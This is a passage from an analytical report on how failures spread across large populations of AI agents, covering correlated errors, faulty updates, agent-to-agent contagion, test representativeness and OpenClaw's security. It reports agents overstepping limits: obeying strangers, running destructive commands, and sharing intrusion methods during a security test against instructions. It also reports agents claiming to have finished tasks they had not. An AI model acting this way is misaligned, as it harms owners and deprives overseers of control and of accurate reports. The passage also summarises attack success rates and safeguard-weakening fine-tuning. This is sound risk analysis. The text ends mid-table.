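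## Whether agents fail independently or together

A population with a given average failure rate has the same expected number of failures whether its agents fail independently or together. But much of the earlier arithmetic assumed independence, including the range of failures expected in most years and the number of clean runs needed to certify a failure rate. If agents fail together, even a correct average can give almost no idea of how bad one year could be.

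### The same average with a different worst year

A million agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, would average 100 failures a year. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is 10, so about 95% of years would have between 80 and 120 failures.

Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failure probability comes from a shared cause, such as a fault in software they all run. Failures with separate causes average 90 a year. The shared cause has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, and when it does, all million agents fail, which adds an average of 10 failures a year. The total still averages 100 a year, but the standard deviation is now about 3,200.

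Nearly every year has about 90 failures, and one year in 100,000 has a million, so no actual year matches that figure either. Somebody who kept perfect records for 50 years would have a 0.05% chance of seeing the common cause produce failures. Otherwise, the records would show a failure rate slightly below the true average.

A guarantee stated for 95% of years would not cover the risk of agents failing together. In the extreme case where every failure comes from the common cause, 99.99% of years have no failures and the rest have a million. Somebody could then promise a year without failures with 99.99% confidence, though an independent population with the same average number of failures would almost never have such a year. A useful guarantee therefore also has to limit how many agents can fail at once, which insurers need to know too.

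### The part of the variance that more agents can't remove

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's result (the square of its standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results. A correlation of 0 means their results are unrelated, and 1 means they always match.

To find the variance of the average over N agents, add up the covariances of all N² ordered pairs and divide by N². Each of the N agents paired with itself contributes σ², and each of the N(N − 1) pairs of different agents contributes ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

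[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As the population grows, the first term shrinks but the second, ρσ², stays the same, so their sum cannot fall below ρσ².

In the example, an agent's result is 1 if it fails during the year and 0 otherwise, so σ² is about 10^-4. When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second agent fails if the first one has. If one agent fails, there is a one in ten chance that the common cause was responsible, so ρ is 0.1. The floor is then 10^-5. Its square root is 0.0032, or 3,200 agents in a million, which matches the standard deviation above.

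Among a million agents, a correlation of one in a million between any two agents' failures doubles the variance in the total number of failures, compared with independence. An experiment on a few hundred agents could not detect a correlation that small, so finding none would not justify assuming independence.

The correlation also doesn't determine the worst case. Suppose instead that every failure comes from an event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and hits a random tenth of the agents. The average is still 100 and the correlation still 0.1, but the worst year now has about 100,000 failures instead of a million, and it happens a hundred times as often.

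### Similar models make similar mistakes

Agents can fail together because they run the same or similar models, because they share some other component, or because one agent influences another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that coincide because agents run similar models.

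Copies of one model have a lot in common, but it is less clear whether different models fail independently. Knight and Leveson studied a similar question about human programmers in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When run on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

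Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

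Much of the trouble came from testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake.

Letting three programs vote on each answer still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average is only about 173. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes much more effectively than mistakes that programs share.

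One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every agent. For example, an owner might have one agent that pays invoices and another, running a different model, that checks them. One invoice in ten is confusing. Each agent gets 10% of the confusing invoices wrong and all the rest right, so each has an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent across all invoices, both would be wrong on one invoice in 10,000. But if their errors are independent only among the confusing invoices, both are wrong on one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

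Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which follows earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. If b and t are the chances that the first agent and its checker fail on a given input, then

P(both fail) = (average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive whenever the same inputs tend to be hard for both agents. Ghanem argues that similar training makes this worse, because a model that treats a mistake as normal is likely both to make it and to overlook it.

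*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes, covering over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer shared 99.9% of their wrong answers, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An owner who switches to another company's model may therefore not get a very different one.

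### When the shared information is wrong

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied models' actions rather than their answers. They gave seven models 64 scenarios for trading a share, with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they averaged five decisions per scenario and subtracted the part explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. They then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

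In this experiment, the remaining behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models lowers the variance, but only to an estimated floor of 0.010. The correlation between models is therefore about 0.48, so averaging over even a huge group of them would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent models.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. Averaging five decisions also removes some of the randomness that would make single decisions differ. However, Kim and colleagues found the same link in a much larger sample. In their biggest data set, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points, an effect that could easily be missed in a study of 21 pairs.

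Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model at a time into a simulated market. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the share's true value. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the share was worth 25–30% less than it appeared. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

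In this case, the false information was at least as much a common cause as the model. Every trader read the same comments, which also told them to trade on the lower value. Something similar could happen to open agents if many of them read the same news site, though their owners' different instructions might lead them to respond differently. Ross and colleagues tested only simulated markets and leave open whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

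### How much of the agreement is a problem

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if nothing else connects them. Whether models appear to fail independently depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because if two of them both give an event a 10% chance, their errors will be identical whether or not it happens.

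The reason for the correlation hardly affects population risk, but it does affect the remedy. If a million agents misread an ambiguous email, the damage is the same whether the models had similar training or the email would have confused anybody. Switching models, however, won't help much if the email would confuse all of them.

A bigger limitation is that most of these studies concern frequent errors. Even Ron and colleagues' programs failed on about 4 inputs in 10,000, nearly 40,000 times the rate of 10^-8 in the earlier examples. Very rare failures could be less correlated if they come mostly from randomness in each model's choice of words, or more correlated if they come mostly from unusual inputs that every model gets wrong.

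### One faulty update

Agents that run different models can still fail together if they share a skill. Suppose the developer of an invoice-paying skill publishes a new version that ignores decimal commas, so it reads €12,50 as €1,250. Owners with automatic updates receive it overnight. The next time such an invoice arrives, their agents follow the skill and pay a hundred times too much. A better model might notice that the amount is odd, but it may not get to check the amount if the skill's code makes the payment.

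If 2% of a million agents use the skill and half of those update within a day, 10,000 agents have the fault. If each receives such an invoice every ten days, they make about 1,000 wrong payments a day. If a fix takes three days to arrive, they make about 3,000 wrong payments before then.

The developer could prevent most of this by sending the new version to 1% of those agents first. That 1% would make about ten wrong payments a day, and somebody would probably complain before the other 99% received the update. But a gradual release also delays fixes, so it makes more sense for new features than for an urgent repair to a fault that is already costing people money.

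Running more tests beforehand does little to guard against faulty future updates. Suppose a faulty update has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year. A three-week test has only about a 0.06% chance of coinciding with it, whether the test includes a thousand runs or 300 million. The runs all cover the same three weeks and share the same updates, so they are not independent evidence about the risk of a faulty one.

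In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve treat a bad update as a shock that hits a whole group of agents at once. They conclude that adding agents does not reduce this risk and that monitoring cannot remove it. They want limits on how many agents depend on any one model.

Their conclusion about monitoring relies on the assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption fits a deleted database or a private email sent to a stranger, but it fits the invoice example less well, because a bank that holds unusual payments for a day can still cancel them. Their numbers are only illustrative, so the model doesn't show how large the risk is for any real population.

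### When one agent influences another

Agents can also fail together because they copy each other. An agent might find that deleting old emails makes its inbox quicker to check, and recommend this on a forum for agents. Other agents might then read this bad advice, delete their owners' emails too and pass the tip on.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics of epidemics to describe how a behaviour spreads between agents. The reproduction number, R, is the number of other agents that one affected agent reaches multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour and can pass it on. If an agent reaches 20 others before its owner notices, R is 0.6 when that chance is 3% and 1.2 when it is 6%.

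Below 1, the behaviour dies out. One affected agent leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. Including the first agent, the average total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

This is 2 agents at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If a million agents would have 100 failures a year on their own, they would have about 1,000 at R = 0.9. A tester who examined agents one at a time would find only the rate of the original 100 failures.

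When R is above 1, a single case can spread through a large part of the population. In the simplest model, where agents meet at random and each adopts the behaviour at most once, a case at R = 1.2 dies out 69% of the time and otherwise reaches about 31% of all agents. With 100 separate cases a year, at least one would almost certainly spread that far. Increasing R from 0.9 to 1.2 takes only a third more contacts, but it can raise the number of agents affected by one case from about 10 to over 300,000.

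R also depends on how evenly contacts are spread among agents. *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025), a paper about epidemics in general, replaces the average number of contacts with (average of k² − average of k) / (average of k), where k is an individual's number of contacts. If every agent has 10 contacts, this comes to 9. If 90% of agents have 5 contacts and 10% have 55, the average is still 10, but the formula gives 31.5. With a 5% chance of passing the behaviour on, R is 0.45 in the first population and about 1.6 in the second.

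Behaviour spreads similarly unevenly in simulations of large agent populations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents affected by time step 30 passed the behaviour to nobody, while the top 20% of them accounted for 62% of the spread. The simulations ran for roughly 20 more steps, so all of these agents had time to spread it. Checking what the most widely read agents post could therefore prevent a large share of the spread.

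An agent may be quite likely to continue harmful work that another agent started. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks, first under normal conditions and then with another agent's unfinished harmful work already in their history. The models caused harm in 0–5% of tasks under normal conditions and in 40–95% when their history included the harmful work. They were also more likely to continue harmful work than to agree to a direct request for the same harm.

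These percentages probably overstate what would happen on a forum, because the models received the harmful work as part of their own task, not as a message from a stranger. Each model also tried each task only once per condition. The experiment didn't test whether an affected agent would influence others, so it gives no estimate of R.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared methods with one another as they broke into Hugging Face's systems, although they were supposed to work separately during security tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

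Open agents differ widely in how much contact they have with other agents. The parent's agent from the school example mostly reads emails from a school, so it has few chances to pick up another agent's habits, while an agent that spends all day on a forum for agents has many. No central operator can isolate the affected agents, but individual owners can reduce the spread by noticing problems sooner. If an agent contacts others at a steady rate, an owner who notices a problem in half the time halves that agent's contribution.

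### How much variety helps

Owners choose different models, prompts and tools, which should make their agents' failures less alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using questions with one right and one wrong answer. They converted each correlation ρ among N agents into an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which follows from the variance formula. The last column of the table applies this formula to a million agents.

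| What the agents have in common | Correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth | A million would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| same model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| same model and same role | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| same model, ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The roles were instructions to reason like a sceptic or an expert in the subject, for example. They helped almost as much as changing the model, which is encouraging because owners already write very different instructions. But most of the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and many of the questions were about popular misconceptions, which models may share because they learned them from the same websites.

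Begin and colleagues also found that training models on human preferences made their errors more alike. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Such training also makes models more helpful and better behaved, so it could reduce the number of failures while making the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

Varying the prompts helped less when the task was programming. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among the outputs of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than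 the prompt or the programming language. The prompts may have mattered less because they all specified the same program, whereas a role can change how an agent approaches a question.

Differences in permissions may be more valuable than either. An agent that has no access to a bank account can't make an unauthorised payment, whatever its model does. If 20% of a million agents can pay without asking, and 30% of those use a model with a certain fault, at most 60,000 agents can make unauthorised payments because of that fault.

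Checks that don't use a language model, such as spending limits on card payments, also help. Ghanem argues that deterministic tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

Using a variety of models doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of failures. Suppose the million agents are split evenly among ten models, and each model has its own 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a fault that makes all its agents fail. These faults cause an average of 10 failures a year, the same as if every agent used one model. But a single fault now causes 100,000 failures instead of a million, and the yearly chance of such a fault is about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Splitting the agents is better if society copes much better with several medium-sized failures than with one enormous one. For example, banks could probably refund 100,000 payments more easily than a million.

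Spreading owners across ten models is less worthwhile if the other nine are less reliable than the best one. If they fail twice as often, moving 90% of owners to them raises the average from 100 failures a year to 190. Each owner has a good reason to choose the best model, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. Ross and colleagues see this as a problem that individual users can't solve.

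### Measuring whether failures coincide

A tester can divide the observed rate at which two configurations fail together by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. Ghanem proposes such a ratio for an agent and its checker, and in the invoice example it would be 10. For Ron and colleagues' 48 programs, the corresponding figure is 3.7. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and unusual cases separately, so that a few very hard tests don't make all the failures look related.

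Joint failures are hard to measure when failures are rare, because two configurations may almost never fail together during a test. Methods for measuring very small probabilities could let a tester estimate the joint failure rate without observing joint failures. The tester would estimate each configuration's failure probability on every test input, multiply the two probabilities for each input, and average the products.

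For example, suppose two configurations each have an average failure rate of 10^-6. If every input is equally risky, both fail on one input in 10^12. If all the risk comes from one input in 1,000, and each configuration fails on those inputs with probability 10^-3, both fail on one input in 10^9, a thousand times as often. If a million similar agents all received one of those risky inputs, about 1,000 of them would fail.

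This approach can't find a fault in an update that doesn't exist yet. To estimate how far such a fault could spread, an auditor would have to list the models, skills and services that many agents share, and work out how many agents a faulty version of each would reach before anyone could stop it. Estimating R requires another kind of test, in which groups of agents can communicate and researchers count how many others each affected agent influences. Wu and colleagues say such experiments are still needed to measure the rates of contact and recovery.

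Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit correlation across whole populations of AI systems, much as financial regulators watch for risks that many banks share. A company could do this for agents it hosts. An auditor of open agents would first have to find out which configurations their owners are running.

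## Whether tests resemble what owners run

A test measures the failure rate of the configurations it includes. That rate applies to the population only if owners run those configurations in roughly the same proportions as the test, and nobody has a list of what owners run.

The possible cost of a mismatch is easy to calculate. Let p be the upper limit on the failure rate in the tests. Some configurations may be more common among owners than in the tests, by a factor of at most w. A share u of owners' runs may come from configurations that the tests left out. Without further assumptions, the population's failure rate could be as high as

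wp + u,

because every run of an untested configuration might fail.

After 300 million clean runs, p is 10^-8. If no configuration is more than ten times as common among owners as in the tests, wp is at most 10^-7, which is still a useful limit. The second term is much harder to keep small. The hypothetical guarantee on payments allows a failure rate of 3.6 × 10^-9, so at most about five of the population's 1.5 billion runs a month could come from untested configurations.

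That is the worst case, but most untested configurations are presumably about as safe as the tested ones. How much a tester can relax the limit depends on how much the failure rate changes when an owner modifies the prompts, tools, permissions, memory or model weights.

### Prompts

Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table gives their results for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

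| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

If people used all 26 wordings equally often, Phi-4 would give a harmful answer at least 0.7% of the time on average. That is nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original wording, so a tester who tried only the original would have greatly underestimated how often the model gives harmful answers.

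The last column shows the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording moves the probability less. The prompts were also single requests for something harmful, whereas an agent's prompt contains pages of instructions and history, so changing one sentence of it might matter less. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of everyday, harmless prompts and estimating failure rates from those, which would be closer to what a tester of agents needs.

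The owner's standing instructions can matter too. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, used test agents that started with OpenClaw's default persona file, SOUL.md. The researchers expected an empty file to make the agents easier to infect. They also thought the vast majority of autonomous agents probably run with something similar to the default. This is an assumption, though a plausible one, since many people never edit a default file.

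### Tools and permissions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tried 205 attack scenarios on OpenClaw and five products based on it. In OpenClaw, attempts to make the agent send out private data never succeeded when the model was GPT-5.4-Mini, but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5. Results also differed between frameworks running the same model. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other computers on a network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% of the time in KimiClaw, a service from the model's developer. They attribute the difference to the way KimiClaw coordinates its tools and to its more permissive behaviour while running.

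The 13 categories average only about 16 scenarios each. If no attack succeeds in 16 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. But the difference between 8% and 67% is probably too large to be chance.

These percentages give the chance that an attack succeeds once it reaches the agent, not the failure rate per run, and most runs presumably contain no attack. If one run in a million contains an attack and 20% of attacks succeed, the failure rate is 2 × 10^-7, about 56 times what the guarantee allows. To meet the guarantee at the same success rate, attacks would have to appear in no more than about one run in 56 million. How often attacks appear also depends on the configuration. An agent that reads public forums will meet more hostile text than one that reads emails from a school.

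### A program designed for one trusted owner

OpenClaw's developers describe it as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Its *Security trust model* allows each gateway a single owner or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can send messages to an agent with tools can use whatever authority the owner has given it.

The default settings follow from this design. According to that page and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, these were the defaults by autumn 2026:

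- The gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. It refuses to open to other machines until the owner sets up a way to authenticate them.
- The sandbox is off.
- Commands run on the owner's computer without a request for approval.
- An agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway and send those agents messages.

The first of these is cautious, and the other three favour convenience. Version 2.0 also added a local store for passwords and keys, but it doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. In October a user tried a later release with a small local model. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), the program's own security audit flagged the disabled sandbox, and the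 agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace.

Suppose the parent from the school example wants the agent to keep working when the laptop is closed. The parent rents a small server, installs OpenClaw on it and opens the gateway to the internet to reach it from a phone. The parent has changed one setting, but the developers chose the others for a machine that strangers couldn't reach. Li and colleagues blame such exposure on mistakes in setting up containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choices by owners. They cite reports that in late March more than 15,000 instances were open to takeover through known faults. The figure comes with the doubtful count of 500,000 internet-facing instances, so it deserves the same caution.

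A test that includes a careful human would also represent few real agents. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment which found that most users told OpenClaw to approve whole types of action automatically. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, explain why many owners leave insecure settings alone. Some don't recognise the risk, some don't know what to change, and others lack the skill to change it. Zheng and colleagues also cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences worked only 17% of the time on average.

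### The 470 advisories

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, people filed 470 security advisories (notices that describe a fault in a program) against OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the program at fault.

| Part of the program | Advisories |
|---|---|
| gateway | 121 |
| connections to messaging services | 119 |
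| rules for allowing commands | 77 |
| passing of requests to tools | 69 |
| sandbox | 39 |
| plugins and skills | 28 |
| text that the model reads | 11 |
| other | 6 |

Only 13 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads or the connection to the model's provider. A tester who sends prompts to a model without the framework would miss nearly all the rest. The most serious faults were concentrated in the gateway, which had 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high.

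The number of advisories depends partly on how hard people looked for faults. They filed 73 advisories in the first 17 days, 150 in the next 12 and 247 in the following six and a half weeks. An advisory also doesn't show whether or how often the fault caused harm.

The most common failures may not appear in such a list. OpenClaw's developers count a misleading message that manipulates the model as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a permission, a login or the sandbox. Yet they describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

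OpenClaw's security shows signs of improvement. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two rated high and none critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action. But owners benefit only if they update, so their configurations can also differ by version. Test results also become outdated quickly. Rudolph reports that version 2.0 contained roughly half of all the code contributions ever merged into OpenClaw, so tests from the spring were run on a rather different program.

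### Memory

Most tests start with a new agent, but owners keep theirs for months. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six OpenClaw agents with persistent memory, email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally and tried to make them fail.

The study describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to other agents. It also describes attacks that the agents resisted. Shapira and colleagues point out that one example is often enough to show a weakness exists. But eleven selected examples can't show how often such failures happen, especially when people were trying to cause them.

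Even this setting differed from ordinary use. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it had not, so a tester who relied on the agents' reports would have missed these failures.

Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment on a live OpenClaw agent that provides better numbers. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time at first, and between 64% and 74% of the time after the experimenters tampered with the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge, depending on which they changed. This roughly threefold increase is much smaller than the largest changes from rewording a request, although the starting rate was already high.

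Memory can also make a population riskier while no owner changes anything. Suppose new agents have a failure rate of 10^-9, and each month one agent in 1,000 saves a bad note, such as "pay invoices from this sender without checking", which raises its rate to 10^-5. After a year, about 1.2% of the agents have such a note, and the average failure rate is 120 times what a test of new agents would have found. (The numbers are invented, and some owners would notice and delete the note.)

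### Fine-tuning

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by fine-tuning two models on a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

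How much training on harmless examples weakens a model's safeguards depends on the examples, in ways an owner would be unlikely to notice. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used the model's internal workings to pick 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. After training on them, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions.

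These experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an agent can do harm without receiving such a request, for example by paying a fake invoice. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of accidents. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

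These models all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may keep their safeguards better. But a 50-fold change, as in Llama 2, makes a developer's test result useless for the fine-tuned copy. Owners who do no training themselves can also be affected, because many people download versions that strangers have already fine-tuned.

### Fifty trillion configurations

Suppose each owner chose one of 20 models, one of 1,000 prompts and five of 200 skills. There are 200!/(5! × 195!), or about 2.5 billion, ways to choose the skills. Multiplying by 20 models and 1,000 prompts gives about 5 × 10^13 configurations. Running each once, at one cent per run, would cost about $500 billion. With ClawHub's 40,000 skills instead of 200, the number of configurations rises to about 1.7 × 10^25.

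A tester doesn't have to try all 5 × 10^13 possible configurations. A million agents can use at most one in 50 million of them, and the rest add no risk to the population unless someone adopts them. The required size of a random sample also doesn't depend on how many configurations are possible, so the earlier sample of about 3,000 agents would still very probably include a type that makes up one agent in 1,000.

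Many faults probably depend on only one or two particular components. There are 19,900 pairs of skills, and a configuration with five skills contains ten of them. A tester therefore needs at least 2,000 configurations to cover every pair, or 40,000 to cover every pair with every model. Running each of those 40,000 configurations 1,000 times takes 40 million runs, which cost $400,000 at one cent each. This test would be good at finding pairs of skills that often fail together. It would miss many faults that occur only with three particular skills or an unusual prompt, and 1,000 runs per configuration are far too few to establish a failure rate of 10^-8.

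### Asking owners for a sample

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of owners and ask to test copies of their agents. Each copy has to include the agent's memory, which may contain years of private mail. To protect that mail, the test could run on the owner's computer, in a sandbox with a simulated mailbox and bank account, and send back only the number of failures.

Testing a sample of the agents that owners run could support a guarantee about the population's average failure rate on the day of the sample, provided that the owners who agreed to the testing resemble those who refused.

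That condition could easily fail. In the earlier example, 0.1% of a million agents have a failure rate of 10^-5 and the rest have a rate of 10^-9. Suppose 10% of the careful owners agree to take part, but only 1% of the careless ones do. The sample then contains 99,900 ordinary agents and 10 risky ones. Even if every sampled agent is measured perfectly, the estimated average is 2.0 × 10^-9, while the true average is 1.1 × 10^-8. The population therefore appears to meet the limit of 3.6 × 10^-9 when its true average is about three times that limit.

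A tester who knew how common each important setting is could correct for some of this by giving more weight to the types of owner who seldom volunteer. Many more owners might agree to share a few settings than to share a whole agent. OpenClaw already has a command that checks an installation's security settings, and its developers could invite owners to submit the result. The agent profiles that Hadfield and colleagues propose would also help, because they include an "agent bill of materials" that lists the models an agent uses. Neither would include the contents of an agent's memory, so the correction would be incomplete.

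### Testing the worst permitted configuration

A tester who finds the configuration with the highest failure rate doesn't need to know which configurations owners run, because an upper bound on that rate is also an upper bound on the average failure rate of any mix of configurations.

The worst-case permissions are fairly easy to identify, because an agent with more tools and fewer checks can usually do more damage. OpenClaw's defaults are already close to the worst case, with the sandbox and approval requests both off, so a test with those settings would be both severe and realistic.

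Prompts, memory and weights can't be ordered from safest to most dangerous. Testers can search for bad combinations, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. In an open framework, an owner can also tell an agent to cause the harm being tested for, so the failure rate of the worst permitted configuration may be close to 1.

A worst-case guarantee is therefore realistic mainly where ordinary code enforces a limit that neither the model nor the owner's instructions can change. Under the earlier rule that no payment over $1,000 goes through without fresh approval, the tester has to check the bank's software and the approval step, but can ignore the owner's prompts. Checking these supports a guarantee about the size of a loss much better than one about how often an agent tries to cause a loss.

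### Allowing fewer configurations

A framework maker or a hosting company could also limit owners' choices. With 3 models, 10 sets of instructions and any 2 of 20 approved skills, there are 5,700 possible configurations. A tester with 300 million runs could test each one about 53,000 times. A company that runs its own persistent agents, as OpenAI does, can fix the other settings as well.

This would support a guarantee about the average of the 5,700, or even about the worst of them if the tester did 300 million runs of each. Either guarantee would cover only agents that stay within the permitted set, and the tasks, incoming messages and memories would still vary. Somebody would also have to decide which skills are safe enough for a short approved list. In an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions that Zheng and colleagues cite, three scanning programs all agreed on only 0.69% of the submissions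 that any of them flagged as malicious.

Owners of open-source software can remove any restriction. Better defaults may still make many agents safer, because the owners least able to repair a bad setting are also unlikely to change a good one. If OpenClaw's developers turned the sandbox on by default, many new agents would resemble the safer test configurations without any effort from their owners. However, some tasks would stop working until the owner granted access, and a frustrated owner might then turn the sandbox off.

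### Reports on behaviour after release

Hadfield and colleagues also propose "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI companies would describe how their released models behave in use. A company might publish one each quarter, covering misuse, successful attacks and the model's reliability, and give auditors more detail than the public. Companies already have most of the data they would need for these reports.

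In these reports the test runs are the real runs, so each configuration has the right weight. A million agents at 50 runs a day complete about 4.5 billion runs in a quarter. If a provider could see a tenth of them and establish that none ended in an unauthorised payment, the 95% upper limit on its agents' failure rate would be about 6.7 × 10^-9. That is less than twice the rate the guarantee allows, and no test before release has established a limit nearly that low on real agent tasks.

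The report would support a guarantee about the average over the past quarter. Extending it to the next quarter requires assuming that owners' configurations, the software and the attackers will stay much the same, which is a strong assumption for a program that changes as fast as OpenClaw.

The provider would also have to recognise the failures, but the prompts and replies alone may not show whether the owner wanted a payment to go through. For agents that run on local models, the evidence would have to come from owners who report failures, or from the banks and other services where the damage appears.

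## How many agents a control would reach

A model provider's report leaves out every agent that runs on a local model, and other controls have gaps too. A bank can't refuse a payment that doesn't go through one, and a software fix reaches only the agents whose owners install it.

Let c be a control's coverage, the share of the population it reaches, and let d be the share of those agents' failures that it stops. If all agents are equally risky, the control stops a share cd of all failures and leaves 1 − cd. With c = d = 0.9, it leaves 19% of failures.

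A second control with the same figures, such as a payment check on top of a software fix, would leave 3.6% of failures (0.19 × 0.19) if agents escape the two controls independently. If the same tenth of agents escapes both, all of that tenth's failures remain, along with 1% of everyone else's. The total is then 10.9% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), three times as many. A third control that missed the same tenth would lower the figure only to 10.1%, and no number of such controls could bring it below 10%.

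Different controls probably miss some of the same agents. Someone who runs a local model to avoid depending on a company may also prefer a crypto wallet to a bank, and someone who never installs updates has probably never looked at the security settings either. A new control is therefore more useful if it reaches agents that existing ones miss. If the two controls each missed a tenth of the population, with no overlap, only 2.8% of failures would remain.

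### When the riskiest agents are outside

If some agents are riskier than others, c has to be the share of failures that occur among the agents the control reaches, which can differ greatly from those agents' share of the population. Suppose the tenth of agents that neither control reaches fail k times as often as the rest.

| How much riskier the outside tenth is | Failures left by one control | Failures left by both |
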